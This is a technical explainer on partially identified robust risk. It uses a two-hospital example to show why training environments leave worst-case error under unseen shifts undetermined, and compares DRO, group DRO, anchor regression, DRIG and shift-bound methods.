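# Partially identified robust risk: what training data can and cannot settle about worst-case error under unseen shifts

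## Robust risk and the limits of what data can identify

The robust risk of a predictor is its largest average error under any of a stated set of conditions in which it may be used after training. These conditions might be other hospitals, later years or a different measuring device. A claim that a predictor will stay accurate outside its training data is a claim about its robust risk.

Training data often cannot determine the robust risk. If some of the conditions it covers differ from the training data in a way that never varied during training, the data fit several values of the robust risk equally well, and more data of the same kind do not help. Econometricians have studied such quantities since the 1930s and now call them partially identified. The idea was first applied to robust risk in 2024.

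### Risk, environments and shifts

A predictor is a rule that takes inputs $X$ and returns a guess at an outcome $Y$. A hospital might use one to guess a patient's days to recovery from their age and a blood test. The predictor's risk is the average, over all patients, of the squared difference between the guess and the actual outcome. Squaring stops overestimates from cancelling underestimates, and it makes an error of four days count sixteen times as much as an error of one. Other measures of error are possible, such as the share of wrong answers for yes-or-no outcomes, but risk here means average squared error unless the text says otherwise.

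An average needs a population to run over. The joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$, written $P$, is the full account of how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs in a population, and the risk of a predictor $f$ under it is

$$R(f;P) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_P$ means the average over $P$. An environment is a setting with its own joint distribution: one hospital, one year, one laboratory experiment. A distribution shift is a change from one joint distribution to another, as when a predictor trained in two hospitals goes to work in a third.

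The standard way to train a predictor takes no account of shifts. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pooled training data, and according to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) it offers no protection when the target distribution differs from the source. The usual remedy, which *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) sets out, is to minimise the worst risk over a class of plausible test distributions. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, call that class the robustness set. With $\mathcal{P}_{\text{rob}}$ for the set, the robust risk is

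$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{\text{rob}}} R(f;P).$$

"Sup" is short for supremum, the smallest number that none of the risks exceeds. If a predictor has risks of 1, 2 and 5 at three hospitals, its robust risk over that set is 5. Most robustness sets contain infinitely many distributions, and someone has to choose which ones to include.

Kostin and colleagues note that if there is a believable probability model for future conditions, a predictor can aim to do well in typical conditions rather than in the worst case. They reserve the robust risk for cases where no such model exists, and for security and safety-critical uses, where poor performance in even one environment may be unacceptable.

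### Sampling error and identification

A finite set of records can leave a quantity uncertain for two different reasons. The first is sampling error. Suppose a hospital wants to know its patients' average recovery time and has fifty records. The average of those fifty will differ somewhat from the true average, because another fifty patients would have given a different figure. This error shrinks towards zero as records accumulate.

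An identification problem is uncertainty that would remain even with unlimited data. Koopmans (1949) named the concept in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* and proposed a test for it. The test is to imagine knowing the exact probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can provide, and then ask what still could not be worked out.

Koopmans's first example is a market for one good. Demand and supply each relate price to quantity by a straight line, both lines shift at random, and each observation records only the point where they cross. Koopmans imagines a prankster who knows the two true equations. The prankster adds two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation and calls the result "demand", then presents another mixture as "supply". Every observation that satisfies the true equations also satisfies the false ones. As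 long as the false demand curve still slopes down and the false supply curve still slopes up, no number of observations can reveal the substitution.

Koopmans then lets rainfall affect the supply of the crop but not the demand for it. A mixture of the two equations can no longer pass for the demand equation, because it would contain rainfall, which the demand equation excludes. A mixture can still pass for the supply equation. If rainfall turns out to have no effect on the crop, the demand equation can't be recovered either. Demand is recoverable here because an outside variable shifts supply without affecting demand, and that variable must actually shift supply, not just appear in the model's supply equation.

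Kline and Tamer (2022), in *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, give the modern vocabulary. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown constants of a model, $F_\theta$ for the distribution of observable data that the model implies when the constants take those values, and $F_0$ for the distribution that actually occurs. All the values in the set

$$\{\theta : F_\theta = F_0\}$$

are observationally equivalent: they imply the same data, so the data give no ground for preferring one to another. A quantity is point-identified when the data and the assumptions together imply its exact value. It is set-identified, or partially identified, when they imply only that it lies in some set, called an identified set. If every value in the set really is compatible with the data and assumptions, so that nobody could narrow it further without adding something, the set is sharp. Many identified sets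 are intervals, though *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) points out that one can also consist of several separate pieces.

For a predictor trained in several environments, "the data" means the joint distribution in each training environment, known perfectly. Two models are observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution in each environment.

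### An input that never moved on its own

A small example shows how two such models can imply different errors for the same predictor. Two hospitals record each patient's age score $x_1$, blood level $x_2$ of some substance, and days to recovery $y$, all measured relative to the first hospital's averages. Patients in the second hospital score 2 higher on age, and the hospitals differ in nothing else.

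Patients also vary in how inflamed they are. Nobody measures inflammation; call it $u$. In both hospitals it averages zero and its square averages 1, and the substance in the blood follows it exactly, so that $x_2 = u$ for every patient. Finally there is pure chance, $e$, which also averages zero, has an average square of 1 and is unrelated to everything else. Here are two accounts of recovery:

- The substance itself delays recovery: $y = x_1 + x_2 + e$.
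- Inflammation delays recovery and the substance is a bystander: $y = x_1 + u + e$.

Since $x_2$ and $u$ are equal for every patient in training, the two equations assign each patient the same recovery time. They therefore imply the same joint distribution in both hospitals, which makes them observationally equivalent. Data from a million more patients at these hospitals would let us estimate that distribution more precisely, but not tell which equation is correct.

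The data do identify the effect of age. The second hospital's patients score 2 points higher on age and take 2 days longer to recover, with inflammation unchanged, so each point of age adds one day to recovery. There is no similar comparison for the substance, because it varied only together with inflammation.

The natural predictor is $f = x_1 + x_2$. Its error on every training patient is $e$, so its risk is 1 in both hospitals, and no predictor can do better because $e$ is random. A third hospital, otherwise like the first, gives every patient a drug that raises the substance by 2 and leaves inflammation unchanged, so the predictions rise by 2 days. If the substance delays recovery, the true recovery times also rise by 2 days, so the error is still $e$ and the risk is 1. If inflammation is the cause, recovery times don't change and every prediction is 2 days too high. The error is then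 $e - 2$, and the risk is its average square, $1 + 4 = 5$, because the cross term $-4e$ averages to zero.

The risk in the third hospital is therefore 1 or 5, and nothing in the records of the first two favours either figure. It could also be something else. A mixed account, in which the substance and the inflammation each do part of the work, reads

$$y = x_1 + b\,x_2 + (1-b)\,u + e,$$

and fits the training hospitals exactly as well for any value of $b$. Under it the predictor's risk in the third hospital is $1 + 4(1-b)^2$. With $b = \tfrac12$ that comes to 2.

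### Bounds in econometrics, and what assumptions cost

The practice of reporting a range when the data do not determine a single number is older than the term "partial identification". *Partial Identification in Econometrics* (Tamer, 2010) starts its history with the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, who in 1934 was worried about regressions (fitted straight-line relations) whose inputs are almost perfectly correlated with one another. Frisch considered two variables, both measured with error, and showed that the true slope between them must lie between two computable limits. One limit is the slope from regressing the first variable on the second. The other comes from running the regression the opposite way and inverting the result. If both regressions give a slope of 0.5, the true slope is somewhere from 0.5 to 2. Frisch called this range the "possibility set" and stressed that the observed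 correlations do not single out any point inside it.

Ten years later Jacob Marschak and William Andrews bounded the constants of a production function, the formula that relates a firm's output to its inputs, by assuming that firms maximise profit. They then narrowed the bounds with a further assumption about how unequal firms are, for example that the best firm is between four and five times as good as the worst. According to Tamer, these early papers had almost no influence on applied work until the 1990s.

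Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, did much to change that, beginning in 1989 with missing data. His argument, repeated in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026), needs only arithmetic. Suppose 80% of the people in a survey answer a yes-or-no question, and half of them say yes. Those who said yes make up 40% of everyone surveyed. The 20% who didn't answer might all have said no or all have said yes, so the true share of yes is between 40% and 60%. The width of this range equals the share of people who didn't answer. Surveying ten times as many people doesn't narrow the range if 20% of them still don't answer.

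Researchers who want a single figure commonly assume that the missing answers resemble the observed ones, which reduces the range to a single value, 50%. Whether to believe that figure depends entirely on whether the fifth of the population who did not answer are like the rest. Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility, which he introduced in 2003 and restates in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), is that the more a researcher assumes to reach a conclusion, the less believable the conclusion becomes.

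Much of the research makes assumptions that narrow the range of possible answers without reducing it to one. In one of Manski's examples, three clinicians' records, taken separately, put a patient's chance of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the chance is the same whichever clinician treats the patient, it must lie in all three ranges, which leaves 0.5 to 0.6. This narrower range is only as reliable as the assumption, which would fail if one of the three took on sicker patients.

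The same is true in the hospital example, where the predictor's risk in the third hospital can be any number from 1 upwards if we assume nothing about $b$. A doctor who is confident that the substance does some harm, but no more than the training pattern suggests, can restrict $b$ to between 0 and 1, and the risk then lies between 1 and 5. Someone who rules out any hidden cause sets $b$ to 1 and gets a risk of exactly 1. Anyone who reports the training risk as the risk in the third hospital needs this last assumption, because without it the two would match only by chance.

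The statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed a worst-case treatment of survey non-response in 1954, but Cochran later played it down because the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Researchers also commonly avoid reporting a range by choosing the simplest account that fits the data. In the hospital example, that is the substance equation, which has no unmeasured cause and also happens to give the lowest risk. Manski accepts that simpler hypotheses can be easier to compute with, but he knows of no serious reason to think they are more likely to be true. He answers Cochran's complaint by arguing that a wide range obtained from well-supported assumptions shows how little can be concluded, and that researchers should face up to it. This seems the stronger position for robustness claims, because reporting a risk of 1 instead of a less convenient range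 of 1 to 5 does nothing to protect patients at the third hospital.

New data can sometimes take the place of a stronger assumption. Kline and Tamer call a randomised experiment particularly convincing where it is feasible, though it can be expensive, and in many cases no plausible data would be sufficient. In the hospitals, a trial of the drug would serve the same purpose as rainfall did for Koopmans.

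### When the robustness set depends on the unknown model

So far the third hospital has been a single environment. Suppose instead that a health authority wants $f = x_1 + x_2$ to cope with any hospital that is like the first except that a drug raises or lowers the substance by up to 2 units. This requirement does not determine a single set of joint distributions, because the set depends on what delays recovery. If the substance does, recovery times change with the drug, and the robust risk of $f$ is 1. If inflammation does, the drug does not affect recovery times, and the robust risk is 5. The authority can specify how far the inputs may move, but how the outcome responds depends on the true model, and the training data do not identify that part of it.

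This is the central claim of Kostin and colleagues. They write the robustness set as $\mathcal{P}_{\text{rob}}(\theta^\star)$ to show that it depends on the true constants $\theta^\star$. If the training distributions narrow those constants only to a set $\Theta_{\text{eq}}$ of observationally equivalent values, then what the data identify is a set of robust risks,

$$\Big\{ \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{\text{rob}}(\theta)} R(f;P) \;:\; \theta \in \Theta_{\text{eq}} \Big\},$$

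one for each model that might be true. The actual robust risk is among them.

Earlier methods avoided this difficulty by assuming that the robustness set was known, or by considering only shifts for which the robust risk could be computed anyway. Distributionally robust optimisation, for instance, often guards against every distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution, so knowing the training distribution exactly is enough to determine the set. In the NeurIPS 2024 version of their paper, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang compare three earlier families of methods and find that none allows for a robustness set that is only partially identified.

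The size of the set of robust risks depends on the shifts as well as on the model. If future hospitals differ from the first only in the ages of their patients, $f$ has a risk of 1 under the substance equation, the inflammation equation and every mixture of the two. Its robust risk is then point-identified, even though the model is not. This is no longer the case when the robustness set includes shifts in the substance.

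Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, developed a closely related idea, and each group cites the other's work as concurrent. They seek an upper limit on a given classifier's average loss in a target domain from which there are no data. The limit must hold for every model compatible with the source data and the stated assumptions. They too separate uncertainty about this loss from sampling error, because more samples from the source domains do not remove it. They state their assumptions as a causal diagram, a drawing of which variables directly affect which, whereas Kostin and colleagues require no diagram and work from several training environments and a limit on the size of the shift.

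## Stating which shifts the predictor must withstand

A robust risk value means little unless we know which distributions it covers. In the hospital example, the predictor $f = x_1 + x_2$ has a robust risk of 1 over several reasonable-looking robustness sets and more than 11 over another. Any robustness claim must therefore start with a choice of set. The common ways of defining the set differ in what the user must know beforehand and in whether the training data then determine the robust risk.

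### A ball around the training distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) usually takes such a ball as its robustness set, with $P$ for the training distribution:

$$\{Q : D(Q,P) \le \rho\}.$$

The user chooses the distance measure $D$ and the radius $\rho$, and the guarantee holds for every distribution inside the resulting ball. The method needs no causal knowledge and works with a single training environment.

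The weak point is the choice of radius. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* notes that a ball large enough to include the relevant shifts may also include shifts that could never occur, while a smaller ball may miss relevant ones. Both problems arise in the hospital example. Suppose that inflammation and chance follow bell curves, that neither is related to age, and that $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ. If inflammation is what delays recovery, the third hospital, where a drug raises the substance by 2, lies at a divergence of 4 from the first. Over a ball of radius 4, the robust risk of $f$ is about 11.4. The risk at the third hospital is only 5, but the ball also contains hospitals where recovery times are far more erratic than either account of recovery allows. A ball of radius 1 gives a robust risk of about 4.5,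 which is too low because the ball excludes the third hospital.

### Mixtures of groups

If the training data record which group each person belongs to, a narrower set consists of all mixtures of those groups. The risk in a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so the worst mixture is simply the worst group. Group DRO looks for the predictor that does best there:

$$\min_f \max_e R(f;P_e).$$

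This covers any future population that combines the known groups in new proportions. *Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) points out that it cannot protect against shifts larger than those in the training data. The predictor $f$ has a risk of 1 in both training hospitals and therefore in every mixture of them. The third hospital is not a mixture of the two, because it has patients with a high level of the substance and no inflammation.

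Group DRO can also fail on the groups it does cover. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa and Hashimoto, 2019) found that large neural networks can fit every training example. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so the method has nothing left to correct, but the networks still did badly on new examples from some groups. Penalizing large weights more strongly or stopping training early raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

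Often nobody has recorded the groups, sometimes for privacy reasons. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, therefore cover every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha_0$ of the training population. Write $r(x)$ for the average loss among people with inputs $x$. The worst risk over these subpopulations is

$$\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\tfrac{1}{\alpha_0}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(X)-\eta)_+\big]+\eta\Big\},$$

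where the plus sign turns negative values into zero. In effect, the formula ranks people by $r$ and averages it over the worst share $\alpha_0$.

Ranking patients by $r(x)$ rather than by their own errors changes the worst risk. For $f$, $r(x)$ is 1 for every kind of patient, so the worst risk is 1 for any $\alpha_0$. If we ranked patients by their own squared errors, the worst tenth would average about 4.4 (again assuming a bell curve), purely because they were unlucky. Duchi and colleagues call this second approach joint DRO and find it often too conservative.

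Their basic guarantee requires the outcome to depend on the inputs in the same way in every subpopulation, which they warn is often too optimistic. For example, if someone predicts reoffending from the type of crime alone, unmeasured differences in income or location can change how crime type relates to reoffending from group to group. They extend the method to allow a limited amount of such confounding. The third hospital violates the basic requirement if inflammation is the cause, since its patients recover two days sooner than training patients of the same age and blood level.

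### Any change to the inputs

A much larger set lets the inputs change in any way and by any amount, provided nothing else interferes with the outcome or its hidden causes. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) explains that, in a linear model, the predictor with the lowest robust risk over this set uses the causal coefficients. This predictor's risk stays the same however far the inputs move.

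If inflammation delays recovery and the substance does nothing, the causal predictor is $x_1$ alone. Its error is $u + e$, so its risk is 2 at any dose of the drug. The risk of $f$ is $1 + t^2$ when the drug raises the substance by $t$, so the causal predictor has lower risk than $f$ only when $t$ is above 1. Rothenhäusler and colleagues consider the causal predictor unnecessarily conservative for the moderate shifts usual in practice.

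The guarantee also fails when a hidden cause shifts. Suppose a hospital doesn't use the drug, but its patients' inflammation is higher by 2 on average. The substance rises with inflammation, so the error of $f$ is still $e$ and its risk is 1. The causal predictor doesn't use the substance, so it can't account for the extra inflammation and its risk is 6.

Even where this set is the right one, the data may not determine the causal coefficients. The standard approach with hidden causes is instrumental variables, which uses outside changes that affect the outcome only through the inputs. Shen and colleagues note that when the environments supply those changes, there must be more environments than inputs. Two hospitals are too few for two inputs, which is why the substance's coefficient $b$ remained unknown.

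### Stronger versions of the shifts seen in training

Anchor regression takes a middle course. It assumes a linear model in which a recorded outside variable $A$, the anchor, shifts the inputs, the outcome or the hidden causes. The environment label can serve as the anchor. The method splits each prediction error into a part that the anchor predicts, written $P_A(Y - X^\top\beta)$, and the remainder. If the anchor is the environment label, the predictable part is the environment's average error. Anchor regression then chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

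$$\mathbb{E}\big[((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-X^\top\beta))^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A(Y-X^\top\beta))^2\big],$$

where $(\mathrm{Id}-P_A)$ picks out the remainder. With $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on errors that differ between environments.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this expression equals the largest risk over a set of shifts. These shifts lie in the directions in which the anchor moved the variables, and their squared size is at most $\gamma$ times the average squared size of the training shifts. Multiplying $\gamma$ by four therefore doubles the maximum size of the shifts in the set.

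Their own example shows what a larger $\gamma$ costs. It has one input, $X$, and a hidden cause, $H$, with $Y = X + 2H$ plus noise. $H$ also raises $X$, and the anchor moves $X$ up or down by 1. Working out the risks for several values of $\gamma$ gives:

| $\gamma$ | Coefficient on $X$ | Risk with no shift | Risk when $X$ shifts by 2 | Risk when $X$ shifts by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 19.0 |
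| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| $\infty$ (causal) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The setting $\gamma = 5$ gives the lowest achievable worst-case risk for shifts up to $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24. Someone who expects much larger shifts should choose a larger value.

Anchor regression learns only from differences in averages. Shen and colleagues' method, Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG), also uses differences in how widely the variables spread. It needs a reference environment, numbered 0, where the disturbances to the system are smallest, and it minimises

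$$R(\beta;P_0)+\gamma\sum_e w_e\big(R(\beta;P_e)-R(\beta;P_0)\big),$$

with weights $w_e$ that add up to 1. This is the reference risk plus $\gamma$ times the average excess risk across the environments. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives least squares on the reference environment, and setting it to 1 gives least squares on the pooled data. Above 1, the method prepares for stronger versions of the training shifts. In a linear model the objective is again exactly a worst-case risk. With two environments, anchor regression covers at most two dimensions of shift, whereas DRIG can cover every direction if the second environment disturbs all the variables enough.

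The two training hospitals differ only in average age, so the methods coincide. The predictor $\tfrac12 x_1 + x_2$ gives age half its true effect. Its risk is higher by 1 in the second hospital, where patients score 2 higher on age. With equal weights and $\gamma = 8$, the objective adds $8 \times \tfrac12 \times 1 = 4$ to the reference risk. This increase equals the excess risk at a hospital whose patients score 4 higher on age. No value of $\gamma$ covers a drug that raises the substance, because the training hospitals do not differ in that direction.

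Shen and colleagues say that a user with no data from the place of use must choose $\gamma$ from knowledge of the field, much as users of DRO choose a radius.

### Nonlinear and non-causal versions

These guarantees rest on linear models. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) proposed an early nonlinear form of anchor regression. In *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025) developed a nonlinear method called CIRRL and proved a guarantee for shifts of limited size. CIRRL trains a neural network to turn the inputs into a few features, then applies DRIG to those features. Sola, Bühlmann and Shen assume that some unknown transformation of the inputs makes the causal relations linear.

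DRIG's worst-case formula still holds if the network recovers the true features up to an invertible linear transformation and a constant. Sola and colleagues also prove that no other predictor with finite average square has a lower worst-case risk. This stronger result requires that the noise and shifts have elliptical distributions (a family that includes bell curves) and that the average shift can affect the outcome only through the features. However, $\gamma$ now measures shifts in learned features, so a doctor who expects a blood level to rise by 2 units has no direct way to convert that into a value of $\gamma$.

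Causal regularisation drops the causal model altogether in the version that Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) present in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*. They need two environments, neither of which has to be an undisturbed reference, and assume only that the variables have finite average squares. Let $M_e$ be the matrix of average squares and products of all the inputs and the outcome in environment $e$. The robustness set is

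$$\Big\{P_e : M_e \preceq \tfrac12 M_+ + \tfrac{\gamma}{2} M_\Delta^+\Big\}.$$

Here $M_+$ is the sum of the two training matrices, and $M_\Delta^+$ is their difference with its negative directions made positive. The symbol $\preceq$ means that the average square on the left is no larger than the one on the right in any direction, including combinations of variables. The worst risk over this set again has a simple formula in terms of quantities that the training data identify.

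The resulting predictor need not be causal. In one of their examples, the second environment shifts the outcome itself, and the outcome affects the input $X_2$. The causal coefficients are 1 and 0, but as $\gamma$ grows the estimated coefficients approach 0.44 and −0.92, because $X_2$ helps predict the shifted outcome.

Berarducci and colleagues choose $\gamma$ by cross-validation, fitting on part of the training data and testing on the rest. They say that clearly different environments may favour a larger $\gamma$ because the data then estimate the limiting predictor more precisely. That precision is no evidence of how strong future shifts will be, so cross-validation is not a substitute for asking an expert about them, even though it looks more objective.

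### A shift bound that can include unseen directions

Kostin and colleagues let the user state the shifts directly. In their linear model, an environment adds a shift $A$ to the inputs, and the effect of the inputs on the outcome stays fixed. The robustness set contains every shift that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[AA^\top] \preceq M_{\text{test}}.$$

The shift bound $M_{\text{test}}$ is a matrix that limits the average squared shift in each direction. Anchor regression and DRIG correspond to setting $M_{\text{test}}$ to $\gamma$ times a matrix computed from the training shifts. For the hospitals, that training matrix has an entry of 2 for age and zeros elsewhere. The health authority requires the predictor to withstand a drug that moves the substance by up to 2 in either direction, so its $M_{\text{test}}$ has an entry of 4 for the substance and zeros elsewhere.

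Combining requirements takes some care. An authority that also expects age scores to differ by up to 4 might write down

$$M_{\text{test}} = \begin{pmatrix}16 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

This bound allows an age shift of 4 or a substance shift of 2, but not both in the same hospital. A pair of fixed shifts $(a,t)$ satisfies the bound only if $a^2/16 + t^2/4 \le 1$, and the left side is 2 for $(4,2)$. Doubling the matrix allows this pair, but it also allows an age shift of about 5.7 on its own.

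If the user knows nothing about the shift, Kostin and colleagues suggest setting the bound to large values in every direction. If inputs from the place of use are available, the user can compute a bound from them, even without outcomes. For example, the average square of the substance is 5 in the third hospital and 1 in the first, so the user can calculate an average squared shift of 4 from blood tests alone.

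This approach has two drawbacks. First, the model allows shifts only in the inputs, so it does not cover the hospital with more inflamed patients. Anchor regression or DRIG could cover that hospital if inflammation had varied suitably in training. Second, if the bound includes a direction that never varied in training, the training data may no longer determine a single value for the robust risk, as with the authority's drug. The next section explains which directions cause this.

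### A computable risk is not evidence about deployment

The designers of balls, mixtures and bounded training shifts chose these sets so that the training data determine a single robust risk. This makes the risk convenient to optimise, but the place where the predictor is used may still lie outside the set. For $f$, group DRO and anchor regression both give a robust risk of exactly 1, anchor regression at every value of $\gamma$, but neither set includes the third hospital.

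Rothenhäusler and colleagues contrast anchor regression, which learns its directions from the training data, with methods that specify the set in advance. Learning the directions is an advantage over using a ball. If hospitals have differed in age before, they will probably do so again, and there is no reason to prepare equally for every imaginable change. But the data only show how past environments differed. The user must also assume that future environments will differ in the same directions, by no more than $\gamma$ allows, and must defend that assumption with knowledge from outside the training data.

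Data from the place of use can sometimes refute the assumption. In the hospital example, the average square of the substance cannot exceed 1 anywhere in Berarducci and colleagues' set, whatever the value of $\gamma$. Blood tests at the third hospital give 5, so that hospital is outside the set. A hospital that passes this check could still be outside the set because of its recovery times, which nobody has seen yet.

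### Shifts as partly random

Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, argue that the worst case may be too conservative a starting point for many applications. Their example is a replication study, where another team follows the same protocol but the populations differ in many small, unintended ways. They instead model a new environment by randomly making each small region of the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ slightly more or less common.

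Under this model, the average of any quantity in a new environment approximately follows a bell curve around its original average. The curve's variance is the quantity's own variance times a constant, $\delta^2$, that is the same for every quantity. Squared error is one such quantity, so a predictor's risk has a distribution instead of a worst case. Suppose $\delta^2$ is 0.01 in the hospital example. If $e$ follows a bell curve, the squared error $e^2$ has a variance of 2, so the risk of $f$ varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of about 0.14. About 95% of new hospitals would have a risk between 0.72 and 1.28.

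Because this approach uses the same constant for inputs and outcomes, Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, can estimate it from the inputs alone, before anyone has seen outcomes in the new place. They also allow a systematic change in the inputs alongside the random one. On three multi-site datasets, their estimates of average outcomes had lower squared error than those from methods that only reweight the inputs.

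Jeong and Rothenhäusler's evidence includes gene activity in 44 human tissues. They compared how strongly 1,000 random pairs of genes varied together in different tissues. For some pairs of tissues, a straight line explained 71% of the variation, and for others 2%. Their model predicts a straight-line relation where the tissues' random shifts are correlated but allows a weak one where they are not, so the result supports the model only moderately. They also predicted incomes in Texas and Washington from Californian data. When they added data from Puerto Rico, their weighting kept the error low, unlike equal weighting or standard reweighting.

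Anchor regression also has a probabilistic interpretation. If the inputs, outcome and anchor are jointly normally distributed, setting $\gamma$ to about 3.84 minimises the 95th percentile of risk across anchor values. This result applies to future environments only if their anchor values come from the same distribution as those in training.

The reason to guard against the worst case is that some shifts have one large cause. At the third hospital, the risk of 5 under the inflammation account is 28 standard deviations above what the random model predicts with $\delta^2 = 0.01$, yet a single prescribing decision could produce it. The inputs would give warning of this shift, since the substance has moved a long way and age has not moved at all, but they would give no warning of a new treatment that shortens recovery without changing either input. Jin and Rothenhäusler's systematic part would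 not help with that treatment, because the systematic part leaves the relation between inputs and outcome unchanged.

Random models are therefore most convincing when the environments differ in many small ways, as in replications of a study. A hospital that plans to introduce a drug already knows of one large change, and should include it in the robustness set even if a random model would give it a very low probability.

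## Working out what the training environments settle

The shift bound of Kostin and colleagues can include directions in which the inputs never moved during training, and the training data may then narrow the robust risk only to a range of values. In their linear model, a short calculation gives the directions that cause this and the width of the range. It uses averages and covariances from the training data, plus one number that an analyst has to supply.

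### A linear model with hidden causes

In every environment $e$, the model has the form

$$X_e = A_e + \eta, \qquad Y_e = \beta^{\star\top}X_e + \xi.$$

$X_e$ is the list of $d$ inputs, $\eta$ is their ordinary variation from patient to patient, and $\xi$ is everything else that affects the outcome. Both $\eta$ and $\xi$ average zero. Their joint distribution is the same in every environment, as are the causal coefficients $\beta^\star$, which give the effect of each input on the outcome. Only the shift $A_e$ differs between environments. It may be the same for every patient or vary among them, but it must be independent of $\eta$ and $\xi$. One training environment, the reference, has no shift.

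A hidden cause that affects both the inputs and the outcome can make $\eta$ and $\xi$ correlated. Least squares then wrongly attributes some of the hidden cause's effect to the inputs.

The hospital example needs new numbers to show this, because so far no hidden variable has been related to age. At the first hospital, age and the substance now each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. Older patients there tend to be frailer, which slows recovery, and nobody records frailty. Each point of age adds 1 day to recovery by itself, but patients who are a point older take 1.5 days longer on average. Each unit of the substance is associated with 0.8 extra days. The substance itself adds $b$ days per unit, where $b$ could be above 0.8, below it or even negative, depending on what inflammation does, so $\beta^\star = (1, b)$.

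The least-squares predictor at the first hospital is $1.5x_1 + 0.8x_2$. Its risk there is 1, and the risk of any other predictor $\beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$ is

$$1 + (\beta_1 - 1.5)^2 + (\beta_2 - 0.8)^2.$$

As before, patients at the second hospital score 2 higher on age but are no frailer, and the hospitals do not differ in any other way.

This changes how recovery depends on the inputs. Take a patient with an age score of 2 and an average blood level, and suppose all the variables follow bell curves. At the first hospital this patient is unusually old, so probably frail, and we should expect recovery to take 3 days longer than average. At the second hospital a score of 2 is typical and gives no information about frailty, so we should expect recovery to take only 2 days longer. Methods that assume the outcome depends on the inputs in the same way everywhere rule out this difference.

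The model covers many causal structures, including ones where inputs affect one another or the outcome affects the inputs. $A_e$ is then the total shift in the inputs, including the indirect effects of the original change. For example, if each point of age also raised the substance by 0.5, the second hospital's shift would be $(2, 1)$ instead of $(2, 0)$. Kostin and colleagues point out that the equations don't need a causal interpretation, provided that $\beta^\star$ and the noise stay the same.

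The model excludes any shift that acts directly on the outcome or on a hidden cause. Suppose the second hospital discharges everyone half a day late out of caution and records the discharge date as the date of recovery. Its patients then appear to take 2.5 days longer to recover, and the estimated effect of age is wrong, at 1.25 days per point. Frailer patients at the second hospital would bias the estimate in the same way.

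Data from two hospitals can't reveal this error, but data from a third might. If the third hospital's patients score 4 higher on age than the first's, the model predicts a delay of 5 days, twice the earlier 2.5. If the actual delay is only 4 days, at least one of the model's assumptions is false. Extra environments are therefore useful even when they shift only in a direction already seen.

### What a shift in the inputs reveals

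Write $\mu_e$ for the average shift in environment $e$. The noise averages zero everywhere, so comparing average outcomes with the reference gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_e] - \mathbb{E}[Y_0] = \beta^{\star\top}\mu_e.$$

At the second hospital, $\mu_e = (2, 0)$. The comparison with this hospital gave the earlier effect of 1 day per point of age. Hidden frailty doesn't distort this figure, because the hospitals' patients are equally frail.

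A change in spread is informative too. Write $\Sigma_e$ for the covariance matrix of the shift. The hidden causes contribute the same amount to the covariance of inputs and outcome in each environment, so their contribution cancels when we subtract:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_e, Y_e) - \mathrm{Cov}(X_0, Y_0) = \Sigma_e\beta^\star.$$

A hypothetical hospital has the same average age as the first but an age variance of 4 instead of 1. The covariance of age with recovery is 1.5 at the first hospital and 4.5 at this one. Dividing the difference in covariance, 3, by the difference in variance, also 3, gives 1 again. A regression within either hospital alone would have given the wrong answer, 1.5 at the first and 1.125 at the other.

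Together these comparisons identify $\beta^\star$ along every direction in which some training environment moved the inputs. Kostin and colleagues write the space of seen directions as

$$\mathcal{S} = \mathrm{range}\Big[\sum_e\big(\Sigma_e + \mu_e\mu_e^\top\big)\Big].$$

For the two hospitals, $\mathcal{S}$ is the age direction.

The comparisons also exhaust what the training data can tell us about $\beta^\star$. To see why, take any vector $\alpha$ at right angles to every seen direction, so that $\alpha^\top A_e = 0$ in each training environment. Then we can rewrite the outcome equation as

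$$Y_e = (\beta^\star + \alpha)^\top X_e + (\xi - \alpha^\top\eta).$$

The new noise, $\xi - \alpha^\top\eta$, has mean zero, is independent of the shift and has the same distribution in every environment, so this is another valid model, with different causal coefficients but the same training data. The mixed accounts of recovery, one for each value of $b$, are examples.

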